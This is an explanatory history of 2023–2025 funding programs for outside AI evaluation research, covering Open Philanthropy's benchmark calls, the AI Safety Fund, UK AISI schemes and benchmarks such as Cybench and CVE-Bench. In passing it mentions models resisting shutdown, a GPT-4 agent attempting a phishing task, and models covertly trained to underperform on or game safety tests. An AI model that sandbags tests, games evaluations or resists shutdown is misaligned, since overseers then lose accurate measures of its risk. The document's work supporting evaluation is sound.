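# Funding Programs for Third-Party AI Evaluation Research, 2023 to 2025

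## Third-party AI evaluation and why it needed outside money

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system by someone other than its developer. The tester may work at a university, nonprofit, consultancy or government body. Between 2023 and 2025, four funders paid outside testers to build tests of what the most advanced AI models can do and to develop better testing methods. The funders were Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic grantmaker; Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum set up a research fund called the AI Safety Fund.

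An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a model's performance. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used the word in its 2025 call for proposals to cover the test conditions, tasks, grading and reporting of results. A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% when the research group Epoch AI tested it, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% at the end of 2024. People with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions scored 69.7%.

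GPQA Diamond is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do. Alignment evaluations instead test whether a model tends to behave well, for instance by checking whether it resists being shut down. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers need both kinds, because a model could cause extreme harm only if it had the skills to do so and either a malicious user or a bad disposition of its own. The programs in this history paid mainly for capability evaluations.

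Several of these programs specifically funded tests of LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent, as Open Philanthropy defined it in 2023, combines such a model with a program that lets it act. The model picks an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The program carries it out, reports the result to the model and stores the history, and the model then picks its next action. WebArena, an early agent benchmark, has 812 tasks for agents, including cancelling an order by its number and finding the café nearest to a university library.

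More difficult agent tasks are also harder to score. In one early exercise, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the volunteer online and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it then built looked unconvincing. Agents took hundreds of separate actions on the more difficult tasks in this set, but the rubric allowed only three marks (complete, partially complete, incomplete), which left out a lot of information about what the agents did.

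### Why outsiders should test models

A developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result. A high score on a benchmark of useful skills helps sell the product, while a high score on a test of dangerous skills may oblige the company to delay a release or pay for extra safeguards. This stake can bias results even without cheating, because a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting and tooling that testers use to bring out its best performance, and a tester who is content with a low score can stop trying early. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. Before that discovery, even an honest tester would have understated what the model could do.

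Someone could also manipulate test results deliberately. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed as an open question how easily someone could retrain a model to do worse on a dangerous-capability test in a way that is hard to detect.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and extremely difficult mathematics problems, is a documented case in which a developer's own test result was hard to interpret. Leading models scored under 2% when the benchmark came out, and OpenAI later reported 25% for o3. OpenAI had run the test itself, with significantly more computing power per answer, and had access to the benchmark. That access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outside readers could not tell from the score alone how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from the test conditions. Shevlane and colleagues had warned of a worse problem, in which a developer trains a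 model to pass a safety test, by accident or on purpose, and the test stops indicating risk. They compared the deliberate case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggested that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

Evaluations began to matter more when developers published safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) that determines the safety and security measures it requires. Sixteen AI companies signed frontier safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy found such "if-then commitments" attractive because someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it is decades away can agree on what a company should do if a model passes a given test. But the agreement depends entirely on the test. If the test misses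 a dangerous capability, the safeguards are never triggered, and governments and rival companies have little reason to trust results that only the developer can see.

Anthropic's experience shows how much judgment the trigger involves. Its 2024 call for proposals, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, reported that in most cases where models had scored highly on a safety test, experts decided the score was not enough to worry them. They may well have been right each time, since a high score on an easy test is little evidence of real danger. But a company's decision to attribute an alarming result to a weak test, made after seeing the result, would benefit from a second opinion.

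Shevlane and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, argued that outside evaluation cannot replace internal testing. A developer's staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders get through the application programming interface (API) that paying customers use. They therefore wanted evidence from three sources: the developer's own tests, research by outsiders with access to the model, and formal audits by independent bodies. Outside access has since improved in places. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

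Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. Anthropic's initiative paid outsiders to build tests for Anthropic's own thresholds, and the AI Safety Fund drew on money from four developers whose models its grantees might study. The Frontier Model Forum first had an independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, run the fund. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum has managed the money itself since Meridian announced its closure in June 2025. A developer that funds an outside test still has less control over the result than one that runs the test alone, though it keeps some influence over which questions the test addresses.

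### The tests that existed in 2023

Researchers had many benchmarks in 2023 but lacked ones that addressed the questions the funders cared about. Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in its call that November and found that most benchmarks, including the widely used MMLU, MATH and SuperGLUE, measured how accurately a chatbot answers self-contained questions. Relatively few tested agents. Some of those used text adventures or video games, and the connection between skill at a game and effects in the world is debatable. Most of the others, such as WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena, set realistic but small tasks on the web, so even a perfect score would not have shown how close agents were to doing a professional's job or carrying out a serious cyberattack.

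Tests of dangerous capabilities were scarcer still. Developers and academics already measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text, but Shevlane and colleagues wrote that very few evaluations intentionally targeted extreme risks, by which they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running), and cited a handful of early efforts. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. OpenAI and its outside testers had checked GPT-4's cybersecurity skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on tests of manipulation, including a game in which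 the model tries to make an unsuspecting person say a particular word.

The same paper described the supply of outside auditors as "under-developed." It asked developers to support outside research with model access and other help, and policymakers to invest in the external testing field and mandate audits for highly capable models. It was a position paper based on a survey of AI researchers and on examples, without a systematic count of tests. Open Philanthropy, which cited the paper in its own call, reached a similar conclusion about agent benchmarks after reviewing them individually, which makes this account of 2023 reasonably secure.

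### What a good test costs

A question-and-answer benchmark is fairly cheap to run once somebody has written the questions, because software can mark thousands of answers automatically. For an agent benchmark, somebody has to design realistic tasks, build the environment in which the agent will do them, which may mean simulated websites or a whole network of machines, and devise a scoring method that gives sensible results for half-finished work. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for tasks that take an agent hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, and for human graders where no automatic check would do. It would accept a benchmark of only ten or twenty tasks if they were consequential enough.

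Much of the cost of evaluation is expert labor. Anthropic found that strong evaluations require subject-matter knowledge as well as coding and AI experience, a combination few people have, and that refining an evaluation typically takes several rounds. Human baselines add to the cost because researchers must pay experts to attempt the same tasks, preferably with the same tools and proper incentives, before they can say that a model performs at expert level. Uplift studies, which are controlled trials comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not, cost even more. Anthropic hoped to see them run regularly with thousands of participants, and named recruiting motivated participants as a bottleneck.

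Some prices are public. UK AISI, which offered a bounty for agent tasks in November 2024, expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. It also gave each builder who reached the second stage £2,000 for computing. At those rates, a single task would take between 15 and 150 hours of work, and a suite of twenty would cost between £60,000 and £300,000, excluding computing and human baselines. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 to build a complete benchmark of web-based tasks drawn from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. UK AISI paid £235,084 for evaluations of models that use biology tools, according to a notice on Find a Tender, a UK government procurement website.

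Academic groups had built agent benchmarks such as WebArena without these programs, but outside money mattered for building harder ones. University groups struggle to find sums of this size for a benchmark that may be out of date within a year or two. By early 2025, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human performance in two of the five categories that testers ran from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. AI developers had the most money and the best access to models, but their results were the ones that needed checking.

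### Four funders and four ways to pay

The money reached researchers in four ways. One was the grant, which pays for a project that researchers propose and carry out. Open Philanthropy used grants throughout this period, first for agent benchmarks and then, in *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* (2025), for a wider set of evaluation problems. A separate Open Philanthropy call covered research on the real-world impacts of LLMs.

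The AI Safety Fund, which the four companies announced on 25 October 2023 (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023), also made grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named new model evaluations as one of the fund's main purposes. The Forum invited the first recipients (*AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, 2024) and chose the next eleven from over 100 proposals (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 2025).

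UK AISI also gave grants, under two schemes. The UK government launched one for research on the risks of deploying AI across society (*Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, 2024) and another, the Challenge Fund, for research on AI security (*Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, 2025). The Challenge Fund involves closer supervision than a typical philanthropic grant. According to AISI's *Grants* page, the institute pairs each shortlisted applicant with a staff member who helps refine the proposal, and it normally pays monthly in arrears against milestones.

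A bounty pays for a finished product that meets published criteria. Under UK AISI's bounty, builders carried most of the risk because the institute paid in full only after accepting a task. In return, people without institutional backing could compete.

Under a contract, the buyer specifies the service and the supplier delivers it. UK AISI contracted for cyber evaluation and advice in early 2024, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2024), a government procurement site. Another Contracts Finder (2025) notice covers the administration of a fund for outside evaluations, which the institute wanted to help it "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite. A later notice on Find a Tender, the government's other procurement site, describes a larger purchase of research and evaluations.

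Anthropic offered what it called a range of funding options, without naming any sums, and let recipients work directly with its own specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The specialists' advice could make a test much better, but it could also pull the test toward the company's view of which dangers matter.

| Date | Program | Instrument | Published sum | Source |
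|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund launched | Grants | Over $10 million in total | Frontier Model Forum |
| November 2023 | Open Philanthropy's call for LLM agent benchmarks | Grants, expected range $0.3–3 million | $25 million by July 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2024 | UK AISI's cyber evaluation and advice | Contract | £293,151 | Contracts Finder |
| April 2024 | AI Safety Fund, first round | Grants to invited researchers | Not in the announcement | Frontier Model Forum |
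| May 2024 (closed) | Open Philanthropy's call on LLM impacts | Grants | $2 million | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | Anthropic's evaluation initiative | Company funding with staff advice | Not in the announcement | Anthropic |
| 15 October 2024 | UK AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | Grants of up to £200,000 | £4 million first phase, £8.5 million planned | UK government |
| 21 October 2024 | UK AISI's fund for outside evaluations | Contract to administer it | £2.3 million | Contracts Finder |
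| November 2024 | UK AISI's bounty for agent tasks and supporting software | Bounty | £3,000–15,000 per successful task | AISI |
| Early 2025, open until 1 April | Open Philanthropy's call to improve capability evaluations | Grants of $200,000 to $5 million | No total in the announcement | Open Philanthropy |
| 5 March 2025 | UK AISI's Challenge Fund | Grants of £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million | UK government |
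| 2025 | UK AISI's research and evaluation support | Contract | £5 million | Find a Tender |
| 11 December 2025 | AI Safety Fund, 11 new grantees | Grants | More than $5 million | Frontier Model Forum |

Adding up the fourth column would give a misleading total, because some entries are sums already awarded and others are budgets, and the December 2025 grants came out of the total that the Forum announced in 2023. UK AISI's contract to administer its evaluation fund ran until 31 March 2025, two weeks after the last date for bounty submissions, so those two rows may partly describe the same money. Some of the money also went to work other than evaluation. The Systemic Safety Grants were mostly about making society more resilient to AI failures, and the AI Safety Fund paid for some defensive tools as well as tests. The table leaves out the Alignment Project, a coalition fund that UK AISI hosts,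 because it supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project* page.

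## Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks of AI agents

Open Philanthropy opened two calls for proposals on 10 November 2023, announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). Ajeya Cotra, who ran the funder's grantmaking for research that could clarify the risks from AI, drafted most of the text of both. The larger call asked for benchmarks of LLM agents and grew out of a dispute among experts. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought that narrow benchmarks and anecdotes had made the models look far better than they were, and that the technology would soon run into fundamental limits.

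Open Philanthropy wanted tests whose results could change the minds of both skeptics and worried experts. High scores should make a skeptic much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions or pose catastrophic risks, and low scores should make an expert who feared an imminent catastrophe worry less for the time being. The popular benchmarks of 2023 could not do this. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which subject experts and forecasters debated near-term catastrophic risks, the skeptical and the worried experts made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so rising scores on those benchmarks could hardly settle their disagreement about danger.

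Open Philanthropy wanted the new benchmarks to let researchers forecast three things. The first was whether agents would replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labor market. The second was whether agents that aimed to cause destruction could do it on a large scale, for instance by stealing billions of dollars, killing thousands of people or spreading bioweapons. The third was whether agents could hugely accelerate research and development, especially on AI itself. With these forecasts, policymakers could set safety requirements in proportion to the risk, and everyone would have advance notice if agents were about to overtake people.

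Open Philanthropy offered generous terms for academic work. It expected to pay between $0.3 million and $3 million per project over six months to two years, including the costs of computing and paid access to models. Academics, nonprofits and independent researchers could all apply, and companies could receive money restricted to a particular project. The call had no deadline, and Open Philanthropy closed it in July 2024, after about eight and a half months and $25 million in grants.

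Each project had to produce a suite of tasks and results from at least one baseline agent. The agent could work in a virtual machine or on the internet, and its environment could include people. One imagined task was to prepare a nice meal for four, including one vegetarian, within two hours and on a fixed budget. The agent would have to order the ingredients online and direct a hired human cook.

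### The "three Cs"

Open Philanthropy judged proposals mainly on construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale of performance, which it called the "three Cs."

Construct validity is how well a measurement reflects what it claims to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and Open Philanthropy illustrated it with the example of measuring well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Some unhappy people will claim to be satisfied because they want to look good, so a high score does not guarantee high well-being. The funder's benchmarks had to measure how much impact agents would have on the real world in the near future, and games measure this poorly. Nobody knows how much economic impact corresponds to a given strength at chess, and a skeptic and an enthusiast would draw different conclusions from the same result. Open Philanthropy therefore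 favored tasks from real professions, or tasks that someone would face in the course of causing real harm, and held proposals based on games to a higher bar. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for its webinar on 29 November 2023, gave WebShop as an example of good practice. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and its designers checked whether an agent's skill there carried over to real shopping sites.

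Consequential tasks are ones whose completion would clearly matter. The most extreme example in the call came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had proposed replacing the Turing test with an instruction to go and make a million dollars. An agent that could do this alone would probably have a massive effect on the economy and pose massive risks. Open Philanthropy set a lower standard. It wanted the hardest tasks in a benchmark to be at least as consequential as those in Anthropic's safety framework, which a competent but not world-class expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours. Most of the other tasks could be shorter and simpler, and the funder would consider supporting some benchmarks that did not meet the standard.

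On a continuous scale, scores rise gradually as models improve. Scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped quickly from below 10% to above 50%, and such jumps give little warning of what models will soon be able to do. Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how to prevent them, but it suggested giving finer partial credit than the three marks of the early phishing exercise. An expert could rate from 0 to 100 how close the agent came, or a person could help whenever the agent got stuck and count the interventions. A benchmark could also contain tasks of steadily increasing difficulty, from modifying one feature in a small codebase to refactoring a large one. The subtasks of a difficult job can supply some of these tasks. For the phishing task, they included researching a person online and cloning a Harvard login page. MLAgentBench avoided the problem by asking agents to improve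 a smaller AI model. A more competent agent can nearly always find a further improvement, so the scale has no obvious top.

To get these properties, Open Philanthropy would accept expensive runs, human graders, short task lists and results that nobody could reproduce exactly. An agent that deals with people or a live website may succeed on one run and fail on the next. In the webinar slides, the funder defended subjective grading with the example of call centers, where customers' preferences determine whether LLMs have surpassed human workers.

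These concessions partly weaken the three Cs. If a benchmark has ten tasks, each marked pass or fail, its score can only move in steps of ten points, which is far from continuous. Partial credit makes the steps smaller, but skeptics can then dispute the grader's judgment. If results vary between runs, a small gap between two models may be luck. Open Philanthropy acknowledged a fundamental tension between its priorities and qualities that are easier to achieve, and chose consequential tasks over precise measurement. That was a reasonable choice for an early warning, but less so for a test that has to persuade people who do not want to believe its results.

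### What the call ruled out

Open Philanthropy would not fund research that designed better agents and tested them on existing benchmarks, as ReAct and Toolformer did, though a project could improve an agent incidentally while establishing a baseline. It also would not fund tests of models that simply answer a prompt in text, such as MMLU and LegalBench. Questions of that kind could still qualify if the project put them to an agent.

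Open Philanthropy also excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests when a user tries to trick it, and tests of alignment, values, ethics or fairness. Some researchers had argued that resistance to manipulation is part of real-world capability, because its absence keeps companies from deploying agents. Open Philanthropy found this plausible but wanted to know how competent agents were when they did not refuse. A score on one of its benchmarks therefore measures what an agent can do when it complies, which may be more than the same model does in a commercial product with safeguards.

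The call also excluded projects to apply LLMs for good, such as medical assistants or translation into less common languages. Controlled trials, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments belonged under the companion call instead.

METR could not apply, even though its tasks were among the funder's examples of good benchmarks and the call directed applicants to its software and standard task format. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded and then ran the organization in which METR began as a team. While planning the call, she noted that METR would not be able to apply. The rule avoided an obvious conflict of interest, but it also excluded a group with more experience of this work than almost any applicant.

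### The companion call

In the smaller call, Open Philanthropy requested proposals for research on what systems built from LLMs were doing, and would soon do, outside the laboratory. It suggested randomized trials like the one GitHub had run on its coding assistant, Copilot, in which programmers with the assistant wrote a small web server in about one hour, compared with two hours for those without it. In a trial at Harvard Business School, consultants with access to GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group, but did some tasks worse.

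Open Philanthropy also suggested cheaper, less formal projects. Researchers could poll a random sample of the public about how they used LLMs, which the funder had not seen anyone do rigorously, or interview people trying to deploy agents in companies. They could also gather thousands of examples of people using LLMs at work, which would not be a representative sample but could reveal patterns in what the models were good and bad at. The funder was especially interested in conditional forecasts, in which an expert estimates the real-world effects that would follow if agents reached a certain benchmark score. These forecasts would help policymakers understand what a score implies, which the agent benchmarks alone did not show.

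Open Philanthropy warned that it was more likely to reject proposals under this call because their value would vary more. It closed the call in May 2024 after awarding $2 million, less than a tenth of what the benchmark call paid out. Part of that money funded an expert panel to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

### Who received the money

Grant pages on the websites of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of its money, describe 17 awards for agent benchmarks that fit this call. The awards cover all three of the funder's concerns, but hacking took the largest share, with five awards worth $7.9 million for tests of agents' cyber skills. The Stanford grant, led by the computer scientist Percy Liang, came to almost $3 million, and the New York University team partnered with New Foundry.

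The largest award went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that aims to build semi-autonomous AI scientists. According to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, the money was for testing how well LLMs can perform research and development in biology. The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*, for a benchmark of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct research in science more generally.

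Another five awards, totaling $3.9 million, concerned research on AI. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* describes a grant to measure how far agents can accelerate AI research and development, and Matthew Kenney received a separate grant with the same description. Open Philanthropy's *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark* covers academic machine learning research. A Stanford project led by Tatsunori Hashimoto ran a large experiment to test whether agents could come up with research project ideas. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* lists that grant under this call.

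Benchmarks of ordinary professional work received $2.1 million, the least of the main groups. The group consisted of Princeton's software engineering benchmark, Carnegie Mellon's office tasks and a data science benchmark from three Cambridge researchers. Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* records a gift of $517,693 for the data science benchmark.

| Recipient | Project lead, where named | What the benchmark tests | Amount | Source |
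|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | | Biology research and development | $2,946,250 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | Percy Liang | Cybersecurity | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Maryland | Yizheng Chen | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
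| Algorithmic Research Group | | Accelerating AI research | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University | Karthik Narasimhan | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University | Tatsunori Hashimoto | Machine learning research ideas | $880,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton University | Arvind Narayanan | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
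| University of Illinois Foundation | Daniel Kang | Hacking | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University | Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster | Academic machine learning research | $756,396 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Graham Neubig | Web-based office tasks | $547,452 | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America | Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
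| Straumli | Paul Bricman | Cyberoffense | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | | Accelerating AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| ETH Zürich | Florian Tramèr | Attacks on published AI defenses | $130,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | With Jacob Steinhardt's lab | Forecasting | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The 17 grants total $18,871,833, or about 75% of the $25 million, though two grants could change that share slightly. Open Philanthropy also gave about $829,000 to Friedrich Schiller University Jena for a benchmark of LLMs, which would raise the share to 79% if it came from the same call. Kenney's grant may be older than the call, since Good Ventures mentions that Algorithmic Research Group's project followed support from September 2023, which may have been his grant.

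The ETH Zürich benchmark measures whether an agent can design and carry out attacks that defeat defenses described in the academic literature. It does not break the rule against testing models' resistance to attack, because the agent being tested is the attacker. ETH Zürich and the Forecasting Research Institute each received well under $0.3 million, the bottom of the range the funder had given.

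Open Philanthropy awarded much of the money in July 2024, the month the call closed. Good Ventures gives that date for the Cambridge and Center for Open Science awards and for two of the three largest cyber grants, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* and *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. These four awards totaled $7.2 million. Because the grants had terms of up to two years, many of the benchmarks could not have appeared before 2025 or 2026.

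### Cybench, LAB-Bench and CVE-Bench

The call produced some results quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play* names LAB-Bench and Cybench as benchmarks funded by the call, and both soon became part of government testing of new models.

Stanford researchers released Cybench in August 2024, one month after the official date of Liang's grant, so they had presumably built most of it beforehand. Its 40 tasks come from four recent capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of security specialists attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string called a flag. The agent receives a task description, starting files and a machine on which it can run commands. It succeeds if it submits the correct flag, so a program can grade it.

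Cybench's most useful feature is its measure of difficulty, which is the time the fastest human team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from a few minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a scale that outsiders can understand. Cybench also breaks tasks into subtasks so that agents can earn partial credit. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) without guidance. No model solved a task unaided that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

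On the three Cs, Cybench does well for its continuous scale and the difficulty of its hardest tasks, but its construct validity is more debatable. Competition organizers plant a flaw that they know someone can find, whereas a real attacker has to discover whether a flaw exists, choose among many targets and avoid detection. Solving every task would show that an agent is skilled at attacking software, but not that it could carry out a whole operation against a defended company.

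LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse published in July 2024, consists of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical tasks in biology research, such as finding a fact in the scientific literature, interpreting a figure, looking something up in a database and manipulating DNA sequences. A small group of questions covers multi-step cloning problems like those molecular biologists solve when planning an experiment. Models can decline to answer a question by choosing an option for insufficient information. The benchmark therefore reports how many questions a model attempted and its accuracy on those questions, as well as its overall accuracy, to distinguish models that often decline from models that often answer incorrectly.

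FutureHouse also gave questions to biologists, who outperformed the models in most categories in the first results. Models did particularly badly when the answer was in a paper or database they could not open, because FutureHouse tested them without search tools. Low scores on those questions reflect the test setup more than the models' knowledge of biology. The setup also raises doubt about how well LAB-Bench fits a call for agent benchmarks. Open Philanthropy had excluded question-answering tests unless the project gave them to an agent, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a task that takes an expert several hours. The questions are still closer to laboratory work than an exam would be, and they are easy to mark, so any tester can run them.

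The Illinois grant went to Daniel Kang, whose group had studied whether LLM agents could hack websites. Open Philanthropy made the award in January 2024 and added $265,000 in April 2025, after the call had closed, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. The group's benchmark, CVE-Bench, appeared in March 2025. It is named after Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of security flaws in released software, and contains 40 web application flaws that security analysts had rated critical.

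For each flaw, the researchers set up a working copy of the vulnerable application in an isolated environment and let an agent attack it. An attack succeeds if it achieves one of eight outcomes, including reading secret files, altering the database, logging in as an administrator and taking the service offline. The agent is either told nothing about the flaw (the "zero-day" condition) or given a description of it (the "one-day" condition), like an attacker who reads about a flaw before the site's owner has fixed it. The best agent exploited up to 13% of the flaws with a description and 10% without one. With 40 flaws in total, the difference is about one flaw, too small to show how much the description helped.

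CVE-Bench has better construct validity than Cybench because its flaws existed in software that people used. A score of 13% is also easy to interpret, because the flaws are a sample of a known and dangerous class. But it gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds a flaw but fails to exploit it scores the same as one that never finds it.

First scores on each of these benchmarks were low, as they should be on a test meant to measure later progress. In August 2024, skeptics could point out that the best models managed only the hacking tasks that people finish in minutes. Worried experts could reply that the scores were a lower bound, because a better agent built on the same model might have done more. The call could not settle this disagreement through task design, because the answer depends on how well testers elicit a model's abilities, which requires building good agents.

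### Did the benchmarks speed up AI?

The main objection to the call was that better tests help developers as well as regulators. A benchmark can reveal a commercial use for a model and attract investment, and it gives engineers a number to improve. Cotra told colleagues she consulted before the launch that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought this harm was smaller than the benefit of convincing people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and of making it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities.

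She ran the consultation as a check on her own judgment. If several funders each consider a risky project, the most optimistic will go ahead even when most informed people would advise against it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. In the late summer of 2023 she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked for years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and asked whether funding this research would be positive or negative overall. Thirty replied. Eleven answered "positive," 14 answered "lean positive," four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favorable, with 16 liking the idea immediately and 11 feeling torn.

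The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not acting against the prevailing view among people who worked on AI safety, but weaker evidence that this view was correct. Cotra tried to include the main schools of thought when she chose the recipients, but they all belonged to a fairly small community in which Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Two of the named respondents, Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, worked for Open Philanthropy. Cotra also asked respondents to ignore opportunity cost, so those who answered positively may still have thought the money could do more good elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the strongest supporters, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

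Two respondents had reservations more specific than a general fear of acceleration. Oliver Habryka would have objected to a $5 million training run that taught models to act in many game environments, but he considered smaller experiments costing less than $1 million probably beneficial. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted the benefits. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test revealed a dangerous capability. His objection would apply even to benchmarks that did nothing to speed up AI, and better benchmarks cannot answer it, because it depends on whether governments and companies act on the results.

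In 2024 a critic made the complaint about acceleration more concrete by looking at who had received the grants, and argued that a funder worried about dangerous AI was paying people whose other work made agents more capable. Karthik Narasimhan, who led Princeton's software engineering benchmark, described his own goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source software development agent called OpenDevin.

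Open Philanthropy had addressed part of this criticism at the launch webinar. Max Nadeau, who helped draft the call, said that benchmark builders would have to put some effort into a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that he expected most of the work to go into measurement. The call also excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent. This does not fully answer the critic, because money for one project can free a laboratory's time and staff for another. However, people who build agents are also the most likely to know how to get the best performance from a model, and a benchmark with a weak baseline agent would have understated the danger.

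Another commentator, who was mildly skeptical of the two grants, thought benchmarks had an advantage over most research that a funder might regret, because it is easy to tell whether the recipients did the job. He suspected that a new benchmark would mostly displace another that engineers would have aimed at anyway, so the acceleration would be small. He was more concerned that the results would be underwhelming for the price. The two awards totaled about $1.6 million, which he considered normal for academic grants but more than the salaries of the researchers who would do the main work.

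The objection applies more strongly to some parts of the program than to others. Benchmarks of office work measure the skill that companies most want to sell, so developers are most likely to train toward them. The two disputed grants and the Cambridge project, at $2.1 million, are the clearest examples. Tests of AI research skill are a harder case because an agent that improves on them could help build its successor. Developers have less commercial reason to train toward the hacking benchmarks. Jonathan Uesato, another respondent to Cotra's survey, was even more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about general ones because their results were less ambiguous and less useful for advancing AI.

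The webinar slides suggested withholding some benchmarks from publication as a further safeguard. Unpublished benchmarks are harder for developers to optimize for, but they are also harder for skeptics to inspect, and the call was meant to produce evidence that skeptics would accept.

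## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call to improve capability evaluations

Open Philanthropy launched its next call for evaluation work in early 2025, about six months after it closed the agent benchmark program. Some accounts date the call to 2024, but it cites the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and a note dated 5 February 2025 on the old call's page describes it as recently launched. The call offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million, with a deadline of 1 April. Anyone could apply, including people in industry. Applicants began with a form that took about an hour, and only those who passed a first review wrote a full proposal. Catherine Brewer drafted most of the call with Alex Lawsen. By 14 April, Open Philanthropy was referring late applicants to its general call on AI governance.

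Open Philanthropy believed that governments, regulators and the public would need reliable measurements of AI, and that evaluators were not ready to supply them. It considered existing tests too easy and too narrow. LAB-Bench was nearly saturated, meaning the best models scored almost too high for it to distinguish between them. It also did not test whether a model could help with a biology project from start to finish, and Cybench did not test whether an agent could discover the most valuable kind of unknown software flaw. Evaluators also understood too little about how capabilities grow to interpret current scores or predict future ones. Outside evaluators already had trouble getting access to models, and tighter security at AI companies would make access harder.

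### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

A test can rule out a risk if a low score is good evidence that the model could not cause the harm, and can rule it in if a high score is good evidence that it could. Luca Righetti, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had argued that existing tests could only rule risks out, so a high score was not enough to be sure that a model was dangerous.

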